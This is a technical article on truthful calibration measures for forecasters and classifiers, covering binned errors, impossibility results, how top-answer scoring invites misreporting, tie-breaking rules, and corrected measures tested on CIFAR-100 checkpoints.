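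More bins would separate the reports of 0.9 from those of 0.1, but the formula then needs rescaling. With b bins of equal size, each Sⱼ is at most n/b, so the sum of their squares divided by n² is at most 1/b. As b grows, the error shrinks to zero even for the worst forecasters. Multiplying by b corrects this and keeps the measure truthful, provided that the scorer fixes b in advance. Hartline and colleagues include this factor in their overview of the method but omit it from the formal definition, so anyone who implements the quantile version from that definition needs to add it.

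With the factor b, the error of the forecaster who says 0.9 and 0.1 for fair coins settles at 0.4² = 0.16. The honest forecaster's expected error is at most b/(4n), which approaches zero only if the number of cases per bin keeps growing. At one case per bin, b equals n and the measure becomes the average Brier loss, which stays at 0.25 for fair coins. The number of bins must grow too, because any fixed number leaves some unequal reports in the same bin, where their errors can cancel. Lu and colleagues state both conditions by requiring b and n/b to grow without limit as n increases. Hartline and colleagues set b to the cube root of n, which meets both conditions. This gives 10 bins of 100 cases for a batch of 1,000, and 100 bins of 10,000 for a batch of a million.

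Their main proposal, the averaged two-bin error, doesn't require choosing b. It splits the reports into two bins at a random boundary between 0 and 1 and averages the unnormalised squared error over all possible boundaries. Equal reports always share a bin, so there are no ties to break. For the reports of 0.9 and 0.1 on fair coins, the boundary falls between the two values 80 percent of the time. Each bin then has a bias of 0.2n, which gives 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, so the error settles at 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064. Hartline and colleagues prove that, as cases accumulate, this measure goes to zero for every calibrated forecaster and stays positive for every miscalibrated one. It also changes only slightly when a report changes slightly, whereas a binned error with fixed boundaries can jump when a report crosses one.

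### Linked outcomes, and outcomes seen along the way

The proof relies on independence to add the variances. If outcomes are correlated, the variance of Sⱼ depends on which cases share a bin, and a forecaster can lower the expected error by putting correlated cases in different bins. Suppose a single fair coin decides two events, so that either both happen or neither does. Honest reports of 0.5 and 0.5 always share a bin, and their averaged two-bin error is 0.25. Reports of 0.2 and 0.8 land in different bins 60 percent of the time, and their expected error is 0.202. Several questions about the same election could be correlated in this way.

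A forecaster who sees each outcome before making the next report can gain by misreporting even when the events are independent, because later reports, and therefore the bins, can depend on earlier outcomes. Suppose a coin flip is followed by an event that is certain to happen, and both are scored in a single bin. Honest reports of 1/2 and 1 have an error of (1/2)²/4 = 1/16. But if the coin comes up "no", the forecaster has overpredicted by 1/2 and can cancel this by reporting 1/2 for the certain event. This strategy halves the expected error to 1/32.

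Researchers have therefore looked for approximately truthful measures of sequences. Haghtalab and colleagues call a measure (α, β)-truthful if the honest forecaster's expected error is at most α times the lowest expected error any forecaster could achieve, plus β. Exact truthfulness is the case α = 1 and β = 0. Every calibration measure they examined fell far short of exact truthfulness. Under the expected calibration error, a strategic forecaster can have zero error on some sequences where the honest forecaster's total error is proportional to n.

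### Hiding which cases will count

Haghtalab and colleagues flip a fair coin for each case to decide whether it counts, so that a forecaster gains much less by correcting for past luck. A forecaster who doesn't know which cases will count can't tell which surplus to even out. The researchers compute the smooth calibration error on the cases that count and average it over all possible selections. This error uses weights between −1 and 1 in place of bins. The weight depends on the report and may not change faster than the report does, and the error is the largest weighted sum of yᵢ − rᵢ that such weights can produce.

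The proof relates both the honest error and the best possible error to V, the sum of p(1 − p) over the sequence, where p is the probability of each event given what has happened so far. When the events are independent, an honest forecaster's error is at most of order √V, apart from corrections that the full proof removes. Conversely, any forecaster's report misses the outcome by at least 1/2 with probability at least p(1 − p). If this happens on N cases, the random selection alone makes the sum of the errors that count fluctuate by an amount of order √N, and the forecaster can't compensate for it. When the events depend on one another, V is itself random, and the proof splits the sequence into stretches over which the accumulated variance doubles each time.

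The resulting measure is approximately truthful, up to a constant factor and with β = 0, for any dependence between outcomes. This rules out sequences on which an honest forecaster receives a penalty of √n and a strategic one receives none. A strategic forecaster may still do better by a constant factor, so the theorem is of little help to a developer choosing between two models with similar errors.

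*Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* adds the requirement that, when the error is low, nobody who acted on the forecasts would have done much better by acting on the overall frequency instead. People who use forecasts often act when the forecast crosses a threshold, for example by taking an umbrella when the chance of rain exceeds 30 percent. The paper's step calibration error therefore sums yᵢ − rᵢ over all cases with reports up to a given threshold, and takes the largest absolute sum over all thresholds. If random selection again decides which cases count, the measure is truthful up to a constant factor for independent events.

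For dependent events, the paper proves that no measure can combine this guarantee with approximate truthfulness if it also gives an error of only order √n to someone who says 1/2 for n fair coins. On some sequences, an honest forecaster's error is then proportional to n, while a strategic forecaster's is of order √n. The difficulty comes from thresholds, where an arbitrarily small change in a report can change what someone does. It largely disappears if random noise perturbs each true probability before the forecaster sees it, because the probabilities then can't cluster at a threshold. With noise of size c, an honest forecaster's error is at most the best possible error times a factor of order √log(1/c), plus a term that grows only as a power of log(n/c).

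### Almost exact, but never exact

None of these measures for sequences is exactly truthful, and an impossibility proof that Gokul and colleagues published in August 2026 explains why. The proof applies even to independent events. Its general form compares two ways of producing pairs of reports and outcomes, both of which use a fair coin to decide the outcome. In the calibrated one, the report is always 1/2, while in the miscalibrated one, it is 1/2 when the outcome is "no" and 1 when the outcome is "yes". For large n, any measure that detects miscalibration must give a higher expected error to n miscalibrated pairs than to n calibrated ones.

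We can turn the calibrated batch into the miscalibrated one by replacing one pair at a time. At least one replacement must raise the expected error, and that replacement only changes the report on a "yes" case from 1/2 to 1. So after some history, reporting 1/2 on a "yes" case gives a lower expected error than reporting 1. Gokul and colleagues build a sequence of independent events in which that case is certain to be "yes". A forecaster who reports 1/2 on that case after that history, and is honest otherwise, has a lower expected error than one who is always honest. Dewasurendra independently proved related impossibility results for measures that must be truthful under any dependence between outcomes.

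The guaranteed gain is small because the required history may be extremely rare. With fair coins, the guaranteed gain is 4/(n·2ⁿ) times the difference between the two batches' expected errors, or about 3 × 10⁻³² times that difference for 100 cases.

Gokul and colleagues also construct measures that come this close to exact truthfulness. They take the smooth calibration error per case, subtract a threshold of n^(−a), where a is between 0 and 1/2, and replace negative results with zero. Chance alone almost never pushes an honest forecaster's error above the threshold, so he has almost nothing to gain by correcting for it. They then add the average Brier loss with the small weight n^(−a). No forecaster can avoid the part of the Brier loss that comes from chance, so everyone's error stays large enough that a small absolute advantage is also a small relative one. For large n, the honest forecaster's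 error is at most 1 + exp(−n^(1−2a)/64) times the lowest possible, whatever the dependence between outcomes.

The drawback is that the measure misses moderate errors in short sequences. With a = 1/4, the threshold is 0.1 for 10,000 cases, so a forecaster whose reports are all eight percentage points too high would almost always get a zero from the calibration part. Only the lightly weighted Brier term would reflect this error. At a million cases, the threshold is still about 0.03.

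## How reporting only the top answer invites misreporting

The truthful measures for batches apply to yes-or-no events that the forecaster doesn't choose. A question with k possible answers doesn't fit this format, so scorers usually reduce it to whether the answer with the highest reported probability is right. They compare that probability with the outcome and ignore the other k − 1 probabilities. This step can make a truthful measure untruthful, because the forecaster's report now determines which event the scorer scores.

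The conversion is standard practice. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), confidence calibration is the most common form of calibration for questions with several answers.

For case i, write cᵢ, qᵢ and zᵢ for the top answer's confidence, true probability and outcome. The scorer feeds the pairs (cᵢ, zᵢ) into a yes-or-no measure such as the unnormalised binned squared error. The earlier proof for that measure still goes through, with qᵢ in place of the event's probability:

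E[error] = (1/n²) Σⱼ (bias in bin j)² + (1/n²) Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ),

where the bias in a bin is the sum of cᵢ − qᵢ over its cases. Honest reports still make the first term zero. But the second term used to be the same for every report, and now it depends on which answer the forecaster puts on top. Since q(1 − q) is largest at q = 1/2, a forecaster whose best answer has an even chance can lower this term by promoting an answer that is probably wrong.

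The Brier loss has the same weakness when a forecaster reports only one answer, because the best policy is then to name an answer that is certain to be wrong and give it a confidence of 0. Reporting a probability for each of the k answers limits this, since the probabilities sum to 1 and the highest must be at least 1/k. With four answers, for example, the reported confidence in the top one can't be below 25 percent.

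### A uniform report that scores better than the truth

Lu and colleagues give a counterexample for any number of answers above two. With four answers, suppose that A always has a probability of 0.5, B and C have 0.25 each, and D has 0. The scorer breaks ties by a fixed rule, which picks B when all four answers tie.

An honest forecaster's top answer is always A, with c = q = 0.5. Over 100 cases he expects A to be right 50 times, and the number of right answers has a variance of 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25. Dividing that variance by n² = 10,000 gives an expected error of 0.0025, or 0.25/n for n cases.

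Another forecaster gives every answer a probability of 0.25. The rule picks B, which is right a quarter of the time, so his confidence has no bias either. The variance is 100 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 18.75, and his expected error is 0.001875, or 0.1875/n. Concealing everything he knows makes his expected error 25 percent lower than the honest forecaster's.

Neither forecaster has any bias, so the choice of bins makes no difference here. Losses that apply to one case at a time are lower in expectation for the honest report. The expected Brier loss over all four answers is 0.625 for the honest report and 0.75 for the uniform one, and the expected confidence loss is −0.25 for the honest report and −0.0625 for the uniform one.

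The gap grows with the number of answers, k. In the general version of the example, the honest forecaster's top answer has a chance of 1/2, while the answer the rule picks from the uniform report has a chance of 1/k. The uniform report's expected error is then (1/k)(1 − 1/k)/n, which is 0.09/n for ten answers and about 0.01/n for a hundred, compared with 0.25/n for the honest report.

With only two possible answers, honest reporting is optimal. If one answer has probability q, the other has probability 1 − q, so the variance term q(1 − q) is the same for both. The forecaster can still choose which answer is scored, but that choice doesn't change the variance term. This holds for any tie-breaking rule that doesn't depend on the outcome.

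### Misreporting without a tie

The forecaster can make the counterexample work under any tie-breaking rule by reporting a slightly higher probability for B than for the other answers. With an exactly uniform report, the result depends on how the tie is broken. If the rule had picked A, the reported confidence would have been 25 percent for an answer that is right half the time, and the expected error on 100 cases would have been 0.065.

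Suppose he reports 0.25 + e for B and divides the rest equally among A, C and D. B is then always the top answer, with no tie, and he is overconfident by e in every case. If all the cases share a bin, this adds e² to his expected error, which becomes e² + 0.1875/n. His expected error is still lower than the honest forecaster's if e² is less than 0.0625/n, which means e is less than 0.25/√n, or 0.025 for 100 cases. With 100 cases, a report of 0.251 for B has an expected error of 0.001876.

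In this example B's true probability is exactly 1/k, so the forecaster must accept a small bias to avoid the tie. When the second most likely answer has a probability above 1/k, he can avoid both. In the tournament, the teams' chances are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A forecaster who reports 0.3 for B and about 0.233 for each of the others makes B his top answer and states its true probability. His expected error is 0.21/n, compared with 0.24/n for the honest report, and the advantage holds for every batch size.

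The general condition is easy to find. If the two likeliest answers have probabilities q₁ > q₂, then moving the second to the top with its true probability as the confidence lowers n times the expected error by

q₁(1 − q₁) − q₂(1 − q₂) = (q₁ − q₂)(1 − q₁ − q₂).

This is positive whenever a third answer has some chance of being right, so misreporting is advantageous on every such question where the runner-up's probability is above 1/k. Ties make the counterexample easy to write down, but changing the tie-breaking rule would not remove the incentive to misreport.

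A forecaster can do better still by varying his top answer. With the earlier posterior of 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, he could put A on top in half of the cases and D in the other half, always with a confidence just over 0.25. He is then underconfident by about 0.25 when he names A and overconfident by about the same amount when he names D. If all these reports share a bin, the two biases cancel. The D reports add no variance because D is never right, so his expected error is about 0.125/n, half that of the honest forecaster.

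### When the posteriors differ between cases

Real questions don't all have the same posterior, but the uniform report doesn't require that, because its bias depends only on how often the rule's chosen answer is right over the whole batch. If a multiple-choice test shuffles its four options at random and the rule always picks the first one, that option is right a quarter of the time, however hard the questions are. Averaged over the shuffles, the uniform report has an expected error of 0.1875/n on any such test.

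The first version of Lu and colleagues' paper contains an example of this kind, in which the honest forecaster is much better informed. There are k equally common classes. Each case points to one class, which is correct with probability 1 − ε; otherwise, the next class in the list is correct. An honest forecaster who reports these probabilities has an expected error of ε(1 − ε)/n, while a forecaster who always gives every class probability 1/k has an expected error of (1/k)(1 − 1/k)/n. With 100 classes and ε = 0.1, the honest forecaster's top answer is right 90% of the time and his expected error is 0.09/n. The constant forecaster is right 1% of the time and his expected error is 0.0099/n.

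A constant forecaster can have a lower expected error than an honest one even when he is miscalibrated. Suppose he puts 2 percent on one class, twice the true frequency, and divides the rest equally among the others. On 10,000 cases in 20 bins of equal size, with ties ordered at random, his expected error is about 0.000006, compared with 0.000009 for the honest forecaster.

However, a uniform report loses if the honest forecaster is nearly always sure. If the uniform report is right 1/k of the time and the honest forecaster's top probability q is the same in every case, the uniform report wins only when q lies between 1/k and 1 − 1/k. This range is 25 to 75 percent for four answers and 1 to 99 percent for a hundred. For two answers it is empty, which agrees with the earlier result.

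When the cases differ, the forecaster can also misreport selectively. Suppose his best answer has a 95 percent chance of being right on half of the questions and a 50 percent chance on the other half. Honest reports have an expected error of about 0.149/n, which is lower than the 0.1875/n he would get from uniform reports on every question. But he can reduce his expected error to about 0.118/n by reporting honestly on the easy questions and uniformly on the hard ones, which hides his knowledge where a user would most want to know which answer is likelier.

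Pooling different cases also makes miscalibration harder to see. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) gives an example with two equally common kinds of patient. A model diagnoses one disease in the first kind and another disease in the second, each with 60 percent confidence. The first diagnosis is right 20 percent of the time, and the second is always right. Together they are right 60 percent of the time, so the model is confidence calibrated, even though its confidence is 40 percentage points too high for the first kind of patient and 40 points too low for the second.

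The same thing happens in real classifiers. Gupta and Ramdas tested a ResNet-50 network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. For predictions made with 50 to 60 percent confidence, the network's average confidence nearly matched its accuracy. But in that range, its accuracy was only about 20 percent when it predicted one class and about 90 percent when it predicted another.

Their remedy is to require calibration separately for each top answer. Among cases where the model names a given disease with 60 percent confidence, 60 percent of patients should have that disease. For the four networks they tested on CIFAR-10, the calibration error measured this way was often two to three times the error under the usual measure.

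Grouping by answer would stop the forecaster who alternates between A and D, because the biases would no longer fall in the same group. His expected error on 100 cases would rise from about 0.00125 to about 0.0325. Grouping wouldn't stop the uniform report in the original counterexample, where the rule picks B every time and B is right exactly as often as the forecaster says, or the tournament forecaster who promotes the runner-up. Stricter calibration doesn't restore truthfulness by itself, because both of these misreports are calibrated for the answers they put on top.

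### How much the incentive matters

The gain from misreporting is small in absolute terms. In the four-answer example it is 0.0625/n, which equals the penalty for a uniform bias of 0.25/√n with a single bin. That bias is 2.5 percentage points for 100 cases and 0.25 points for 10,000. If one model is overconfident by ten points and another by two, a batch of 10,000 cases will still rank them correctly. The flaw matters when the models are already close to calibrated, which is when developers are most likely to need a precise measure.

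The comparison is also safe when every candidate gives the same answers. The qᵢ are then fixed, so the variance term is constant and the measure is truthful about the confidences. A common example is temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. This makes the report flatter or sharper but never changes the order of the answers, so a developer can use the measure to choose between temperatures for one model. Comparing two models, or two checkpoints of one model, is riskier because their top answers differ.

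Lu and colleagues ran such a comparison on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. They trained a small image classifier 40 times on different amounts of data, saving checkpoints during each run. After temperature scaling, they used 5,000 test images to calculate the rank correlation, across checkpoints, between classification error and the squared calibration error of the top answer. A correlation near 1 means that more accurate checkpoints also have lower calibration error.

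| Bins | Checkpoints of one model | Checkpoints of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| 5 | −0.12 | 0.58 |

With five bins, the more accurate checkpoints of the single model tended to have slightly higher calibration errors. The agreement at 2,000 bins is unsurprising because each bin then holds two or three images, so the measure is close to the ordinary Brier loss of the confidence.

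These figures show that the ranking depends heavily on the number of bins, but they don't isolate the incentive to switch answers. Temperature scaling leaves some miscalibration, and with few bins even a small amount noticeably raises the expected error. If q(1 − q) averages 0.12, for example, a bias of about one percentage point in each of the five bins adds as much to the expected error as chance does. Some of the less accurate checkpoints may therefore really have been better calibrated.

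### Fixed, random and set-valued tie-breaking

The way a scorer breaks ties affects accuracy and calibration as well as incentives, though ties don't cause the misreporting. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (2026) observes that formal definitions of calibration have typically ignored ties. Gupta and Ramdas let the scorer break ties in any way.

Ties are common when a model rounds its probabilities or sorts them into a few levels. *Multi-Class Uncertainty Calibration via Mutual Information Maximization-based Binning* (2020) describes a way of binning probabilities that appears to preserve accuracy. The method does this by tying many classes for first place, each with the same very small confidence, so the paper rejects it.

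For a fully calibrated forecaster, it doesn't matter which tied answer the scorer picks. If he honestly reports 0.35 for both A and B, either one is right 35 percent of the time. Tie-breaking changes his results only if the tied answers have different true probabilities, in which case he was wrong to report a tie. The table gives the results for the uniform report when the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, with 100 cases in one bin.

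| Treatment of the four-way tie | Confidence | Right | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule picks A | 25% | 50% | 0.065 |
| Fixed rule picks B or C | 25% | 25% | 0.0019 |
| Fixed rule picks D | 25% | 0% | 0.0625 |
| Random pick | 25% | 25% | 0.0019 |
| All tied answers, with their total probability | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| All tied answers, with the probability of one | 25% | 100% | 0.5625 |
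| No tie: honest report | 50% | 50% | 0.0025 |

A fixed tie-breaking rule gives the same result in every repeat of the evaluation, but its accuracy on tied reports depends on which answer it favours, and it distorts the overall count of answers. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (2024) calculates the distortion for a calibrated classifier. If a share of the cases has equal probabilities for all K labels and the rule always gives those cases the same label, the classifier overstates that label's frequency by (K − 1)/K times the share. With four labels and such ties in 20 percent of cases, the label's frequency would be 15 percentage points too high.

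Random tie-breaking removes this distortion on average, but it makes the uniform report a more reliable way to cheat. Under a fixed rule, the cheat works only if the favoured answer is right about 1/k of the time. If the scorer picks among all k answers at random, the pick is right with probability 1/k under every posterior, so a uniform report is always confidence calibrated, even if the forecaster knows nothing about the questions. Its expected error is (1/k)(1 − 1/k)/n, even if the same answer is right in every case.

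Splitting the credit among tied answers is worse than picking one at random. If the scorer gives a tied report 1/4 of a point whenever one of its four tied answers is right, the uniform report gets exactly 1/4 in every case. This equals its stated confidence, so its calibration error is zero on every batch. Picking at random gives the same average score, but the outcomes vary, and only that variation gives the uniform report any calibration error.

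*Hierarchies of Calibration* treats the top answer as the set of all answers tied for the highest probability, and the set's probability is the number of tied answers times the probability of each. This is a natural description of the forecast, and an honest forecaster who gives A and B 0.35 each is right 70 percent of the time about a set to which he gives 70 percent. But scoring forecasters on this set would let them avoid all error by reporting every answer as equally likely. With k possible answers, that report claims with 100 percent confidence that one of the k will be right, which is always true. Scoring the set would also remove the protection that questions with two answers otherwise have, since a forecaster who says "50-50" every time would have an error of zero.

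Scoring goes wrong if the scorer accepts any tied answer but compares the result with the probability of only one. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) defines top-answer calibration this way, requiring the outcome to be in the set of top answers as often as the highest single probability indicates. The definition works when there is one top answer. But if A and B tie at 0.35, an honest forecaster is right 70 percent of the time and is scored as if he had claimed 35 percent, so he looks badly underconfident. Accepting whichever tied answer turns out to be right in effect uses the outcome to break the tie, a mistake that a sorting routine can also make with equal reports.

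A fixed rule is the best of these choices for measuring calibration. It leaves honest forecasters' expected scores unchanged, gives repeatable results, and prevents a uniform report from being calibrated under every posterior. The measure still needs a correction for the choice of answer before honest reporting is optimal. Ties between vote counts are different because the draws create them, and no forecaster has stated equal probabilities.

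### When a tie calls for a particular mixture

Ties can also matter when the loss is truthful. Under the confidence loss, all the tied answers are equally good to name if their true probabilities are equal. A forecaster who isn't sure they are equal may have to choose between them with specific probabilities. Kong and colleagues found this while studying how to correct a model's confidence without knowing any right answers.

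Kong and colleagues start with a strong model that is miscalibrated and a weaker reference model that is calibrated. In their experiments, these are the instruction-tuned and base versions of the same language model. The reference model's calibration limits what the true probabilities can be. Of the remaining possibilities, they choose the one under which the strong model's reports have the smallest excess confidence loss. They then replace each report with the top answer and confidence that this choice implies. They prove that the replacement can guarantee a minimum improvement in expected loss, whichever of the remaining possibilities is true. The guarantee is positive exactly when the two models' reports can't both be calibrated.

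If the chosen probabilities have a single top answer for every report, the replacement involves no randomness. If some answers tie, the guarantee may require picking among them at random with particular probabilities.

Suppose, for example, that a strong model answers yes-or-no questions. It answers "yes" with 90 percent confidence on half of them (group 1) and with 60 percent confidence on the other half (group 2). The reference model gives 50 percent every time and is calibrated, so "yes" is correct on exactly half of all the questions. If "yes" is correct for a share x of group 1, it must be correct for a share 1 − x of group 2, but x could be anything from 0 to 1.

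Excess loss is smallest at x = 0.5, where "yes" and "no" tie in both groups. The corrected confidence is therefore 50 percent everywhere, and only the choice of answer is left. Every choice lowers the expected loss by 0.085 if x is 0.5, but at other values of x the change depends on the choice.

| Expected confidence loss | x = 0 | x = 0.5 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reports | −0.015 | −0.165 | −0.315 |
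| Always "yes" at 50% | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Fair coin at 50% | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| "Yes" in group 1, "no" in group 2, at 50% | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| "Yes" 65% of the time in group 1 and 35% in group 2, at 50% | −0.10 | −0.25 | −0.40 |

A fair coin and a fixed "yes" both make the model worse if group 1 contains all the questions with the answer "yes". Saying "yes" in one group and "no" in the other makes the model worse if the groups are reversed. The last rule improves the loss by 0.085 for every x, which is the best possible guarantee.

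The rule works because it outputs "yes" 30 percentage points more often in group 1 than in group 2, which matches the difference between the model's original confidences. Its expected loss therefore changes with x at the same rate as the original model's. Any other pair of rates with that difference would also work, such as 100 and 70 percent. Kong and colleagues give the general condition that a mixture must satisfy and a way to compute such a mixture. A fixed rule or an even split is good enough only if it meets that condition, which it sometimes does.

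## Measures that restore truthfulness

The binned squared error of the top answer is no longer truthful because the forecaster's report determines which answer is scored. Lu and colleagues propose two fixes. The classwise error scores every answer, so the forecaster cannot choose which one is scored. The corrected confidence error still scores only the top answer but adds a small penalty when that answer is wrong.

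### Scoring every answer

A question with k possible answers contains k yes-or-no questions: is A right, is B right, and so on. To compute the classwise error, the scorer applies a truthful yes-or-no measure, such as the unnormalised binned squared error, separately to the n probabilities reported for each answer, then averages the k results.

Averaging the errors over the k answers keeps the measure truthful. For any answer A, whether A is right in a given case is an event with a fixed probability, whatever the forecaster reports, and the cases are independent. The yes-or-no theorem therefore applies, and no set of reports for A has a lower expected error than A's true probabilities. Since this holds for every answer, an honest report minimises all k expected errors at once, and therefore their average. The k outcomes within a case are dependent, since only one answer can be right, but this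 doesn't affect the result because the expectation of an average is always the average of the expectations.

This argument works for any truthful yes-or-no measure, but averaging doesn't make an untruthful one truthful. For example, with two answers and symmetrical bins, the absolute binned error is the same for "yes" as for "no", so the average of the two equals that error and still favours the forecaster who always says 1/2.

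With the squared measure, an honest forecaster's expected classwise error is the expected Brier loss divided by kn. In the earlier counterexample, where the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, this is 0.625/(4n), or about 0.156/n. The uniform report has the same variance, but it is 25 percentage points too low for A and 25 too high for D in every case. With one bin, this adds (0.0625 + 0.0625)/4, or about 0.031, regardless of the number of cases. On 100 cases, the expected error is about 0.0016 for the honest forecaster and 0.0328 for the uniform one.

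The uniform report has no bias on average when a test's options are shuffled, but it still does worse than honest reporting. Its expected error is 0.75/(4n), or about 0.188/n.

Computing the classwise error requires a probability for every possible answer. A language model that writes one answer and one number doesn't give probabilities for the other answers, and for free text nobody can list all the possible answers.

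### Charging for wrong answers

The corrected confidence error is

(S₁² + … + S_b²)/n² + (1/n) × (share of top answers that are wrong),

where Sⱼ is the sum of cᵢ − zᵢ over the cases in bin j. The expected value of the first part is already known: squared bias plus a variance of q(1 − q) for each case, all divided by n². The correction adds 1 − q for each case, also divided by n². Since

q(1 − q) + (1 − q) = 1 − q²,

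the total is

E[error] = (1/n²) Σⱼ (bias in bin j)² + (1/n²) Σ (1 − qᵢ²).

The term 1 − q² always falls as q rises, unlike the old variance term. It is smallest when the report puts the most likely answer on top in every case, and the bias is zero when the report states that answer's true probability. An honest report does both, so no other report has a lower expected error.

| Report in the four-answer example, one bin | Top answer right | n × expected error, uncorrected | n × expected error, corrected |
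|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Uniform, rule picks B | 25% | 0.1875 | 0.9375 |
| A on top in half the cases and D in the other half, each at just over 25% | 25% | 0.125 | 0.875 |

The correction reverses the ranking of the honest and uniform reports and removes the advantage of the forecaster who alternates between A and D. In the tournament, the honest report now has an expected error of 0.84/n, compared with 0.91/n for promoting the runner-up at its true probability.

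The weight on accuracy matters here, as it does in the confidence loss. A scorer who multiplies the binned error by b to keep it from shrinking as the number of bins grows must also multiply the correction by b. Otherwise the relative weight on accuracy falls to 1/b, and the incentive to switch answers can return.

Tie-breaking among the likeliest answers is now harmless. If an honest report has several top answers, they all have the same q, so 1 − q² is the same whichever one the scorer picks, by a fixed rule or at random. If a dishonest report contains a tie, the rule might pick the likeliest answer, but it can't pick a better one.

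The scorer must pick one answer, though. If he splits the credit among tied answers instead, the uniform report's calibration error is still zero, and its correction is only 0.75/n. That equals the honest forecaster's expected error in the four-answer example and is lower than the honest forecaster's 0.84/n in the tournament.

The two repairs require different amounts of honesty. A forecaster who reports (0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3) in the tournament, swapping the chances of B and D, gets the best possible corrected confidence error, because his top answer and its confidence are both correct. With one bin, his classwise error rises by (0.04 + 0.04)/4 = 0.02. Both repairs also depend on the conditions of the yes-or-no proof, so the impossibility result of Gokul and colleagues still applies to them when outcomes arrive between reports.

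### Why the correction fades

The correction is never more than 1/n, so it disappears as the batch grows, and the measure still tests calibration. If the weight on the error rate stayed at 1, a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose top answer is right 60 percent of the time would have an error of at least 0.4 however large the batch. With a weight of 1/n, a calibrated forecaster's expected error is at most 1/n and goes to zero, while a miscalibrated forecaster's error stays positive under the same conditions on the bins as before.

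But the incentive to be honest shrinks at the same rate. In the four-answer example, the gap between the honest and uniform reports is 0.1875/n, or about 0.0019 for 100 cases and 0.000019 for 10,000. With one bin, a forecaster who hides everything he knows loses as much as one whose confidence is off by 0.43/√n in every case, which is 4.3 percentage points for 100 cases and 0.43 points for 10,000.

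A larger batch doesn't make it easier to see who was honest, either. With one bin, the honest forecaster's error varies by chance from batch to batch, with a standard deviation of about 0.35/n, nearly twice the gap. The gap and the standard deviation shrink at the same rate, so the honest forecaster is about as likely to lose by bad luck on a million cases as on a thousand. More bins help because the luck averages out across them. With 20 bins, the standard deviation is about 0.08/n.

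With one case per bin, the corrected confidence error equals (1 + the average confidence loss)/n. The confidence loss, which Kong and colleagues treat as a loss for a single case, differs between the two reports by 0.1875 per case at every batch size. It is therefore the measure to use when rewarding a model for honest answers, while the corrected error is for measuring calibration without penalizing honesty.

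### When a more informative forecaster scores better

Truthfulness concerns how the honest report scores against every other report, but developers usually need to compare two imperfect models, neither of which reports the true posterior.

Lu and colleagues say that one forecaster dominates another if its expected loss is no larger under every proper loss. Each proper loss corresponds to a decision problem in which someone takes the action that looks best given the forecast and then incurs the resulting loss. Relying on the dominant forecaster is therefore at least as good in expectation as relying on the other, whatever the decision. For calibrated forecasters, dominance is the ordering of information that Blackwell introduced in 1951.

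By the ranking theorem, a calibrated forecaster that dominates another calibrated forecaster never has a larger expected error under a truthful measure of this kind, for any batch size or number of bins. When the cases are a random sample and the forecaster is calibrated, the bias averages to zero in every bin. The expected classwise error is then the expected Brier loss divided by kn, and the expected corrected error is 1 plus the expected confidence loss, divided by n. Neither formula depends on the number of bins. Both losses are proper, so the dominant forecaster can't do worse on either.

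The earlier example with 100 equally common classes shows the difference. Both forecasters are calibrated, but one knows which class is right 90 percent of the time and which is right the remaining 10 percent, while the other gives every class 1 percent.

| n × expected error | Informed forecaster | Constant forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Top answer, uncorrected | 0.09 | 0.0099 |
| Top answer, corrected | 0.19 | 0.9999 |
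| Classwise | 0.0018 | 0.0099 |

The theorem doesn't apply to the many pairs of forecasters that have no such order because one is better for some decisions and worse for others.

It also can't hold for miscalibrated forecasters in general. Hartline and colleagues give an example in which outcomes alternate between "no" and "yes". A forecaster who always says 50 percent is calibrated, and so is one who predicts every outcome perfectly. A third forecaster, halfway between them, alternates between 25 and 75 percent. His forecasts are closer to the truth than a constant 50 percent, and his Brier loss is lower, at 0.0625 compared with 0.25. But he is badly miscalibrated, since events he puts at 75 percent always happen. Any measure that detects this must rank him below the forecaster who always says 50 percent, even though that forecaster knows less.

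Lu and colleagues extend the theorem to forecasters that are nearly calibrated, as long as the difference in loss is bigger than what the remaining bias adds. This condition gets harder to meet as the batch size n grows, because the difference in loss is divided by n and a constant bias isn't. Suppose one model is right 90 percent of the time and always claims 100 percent confidence, while another is right 50 percent of the time and always claims 50 percent. With one bin, their expected corrected errors are 0.01 + 0.19/n and 0.75/n, so the more accurate model has the lower expected error only when the batch has fewer than 56 cases.

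### The number of bins in practice

Researchers noticed that calibration rankings depend on the bins well before anyone had a truthful measure. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) compared how different calibration measures rank the same ten models and recommended adaptive bins, which hold equal numbers of cases, to make the rankings more stable. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that even the sign of the relationship between accuracy and calibration changes with the number of bins. The paper attributes this to a bias in the calibration estimate that depends on accuracy and grows with the number of bins.

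*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) sorts the cases by reported probability and compares neighbours instead of using bins. This requires reports on a single scale, so with k answers a scorer still has to decide whether to apply it to the top answer or to each answer separately.

Lu and colleagues tested their repairs on the same CIFAR-100 checkpoints they used to measure the uncorrected error. The nine models are three small versions of MobileNetV3 and six ResNets with between 10 and 152 layers. Others had already trained all nine on ImageNet, a larger image collection. Lu and colleagues trained each model further, separately on 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of the CIFAR-100 training images, which gave 45 runs. The single model with 40 runs is the largest MobileNetV3. They chose each checkpoint's temperature on 5,000 separate validation images.

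The table gives the rank correlation between classification error and each calibration error. The standard measure uses absolute differences and equal-width bins on the top answer.

| Measure | One model, 2,000 bins | One model, 20 bins | One model, 5 bins | Nine models, 2,000 bins | Nine models, 20 bins | Nine models, 5 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.972 | −0.009 | −0.277 | 0.974 | 0.654 | 0.604 |
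| Corrected | 0.998 | 0.691 | 0.272 | 0.999 | 0.891 | 0.753 |
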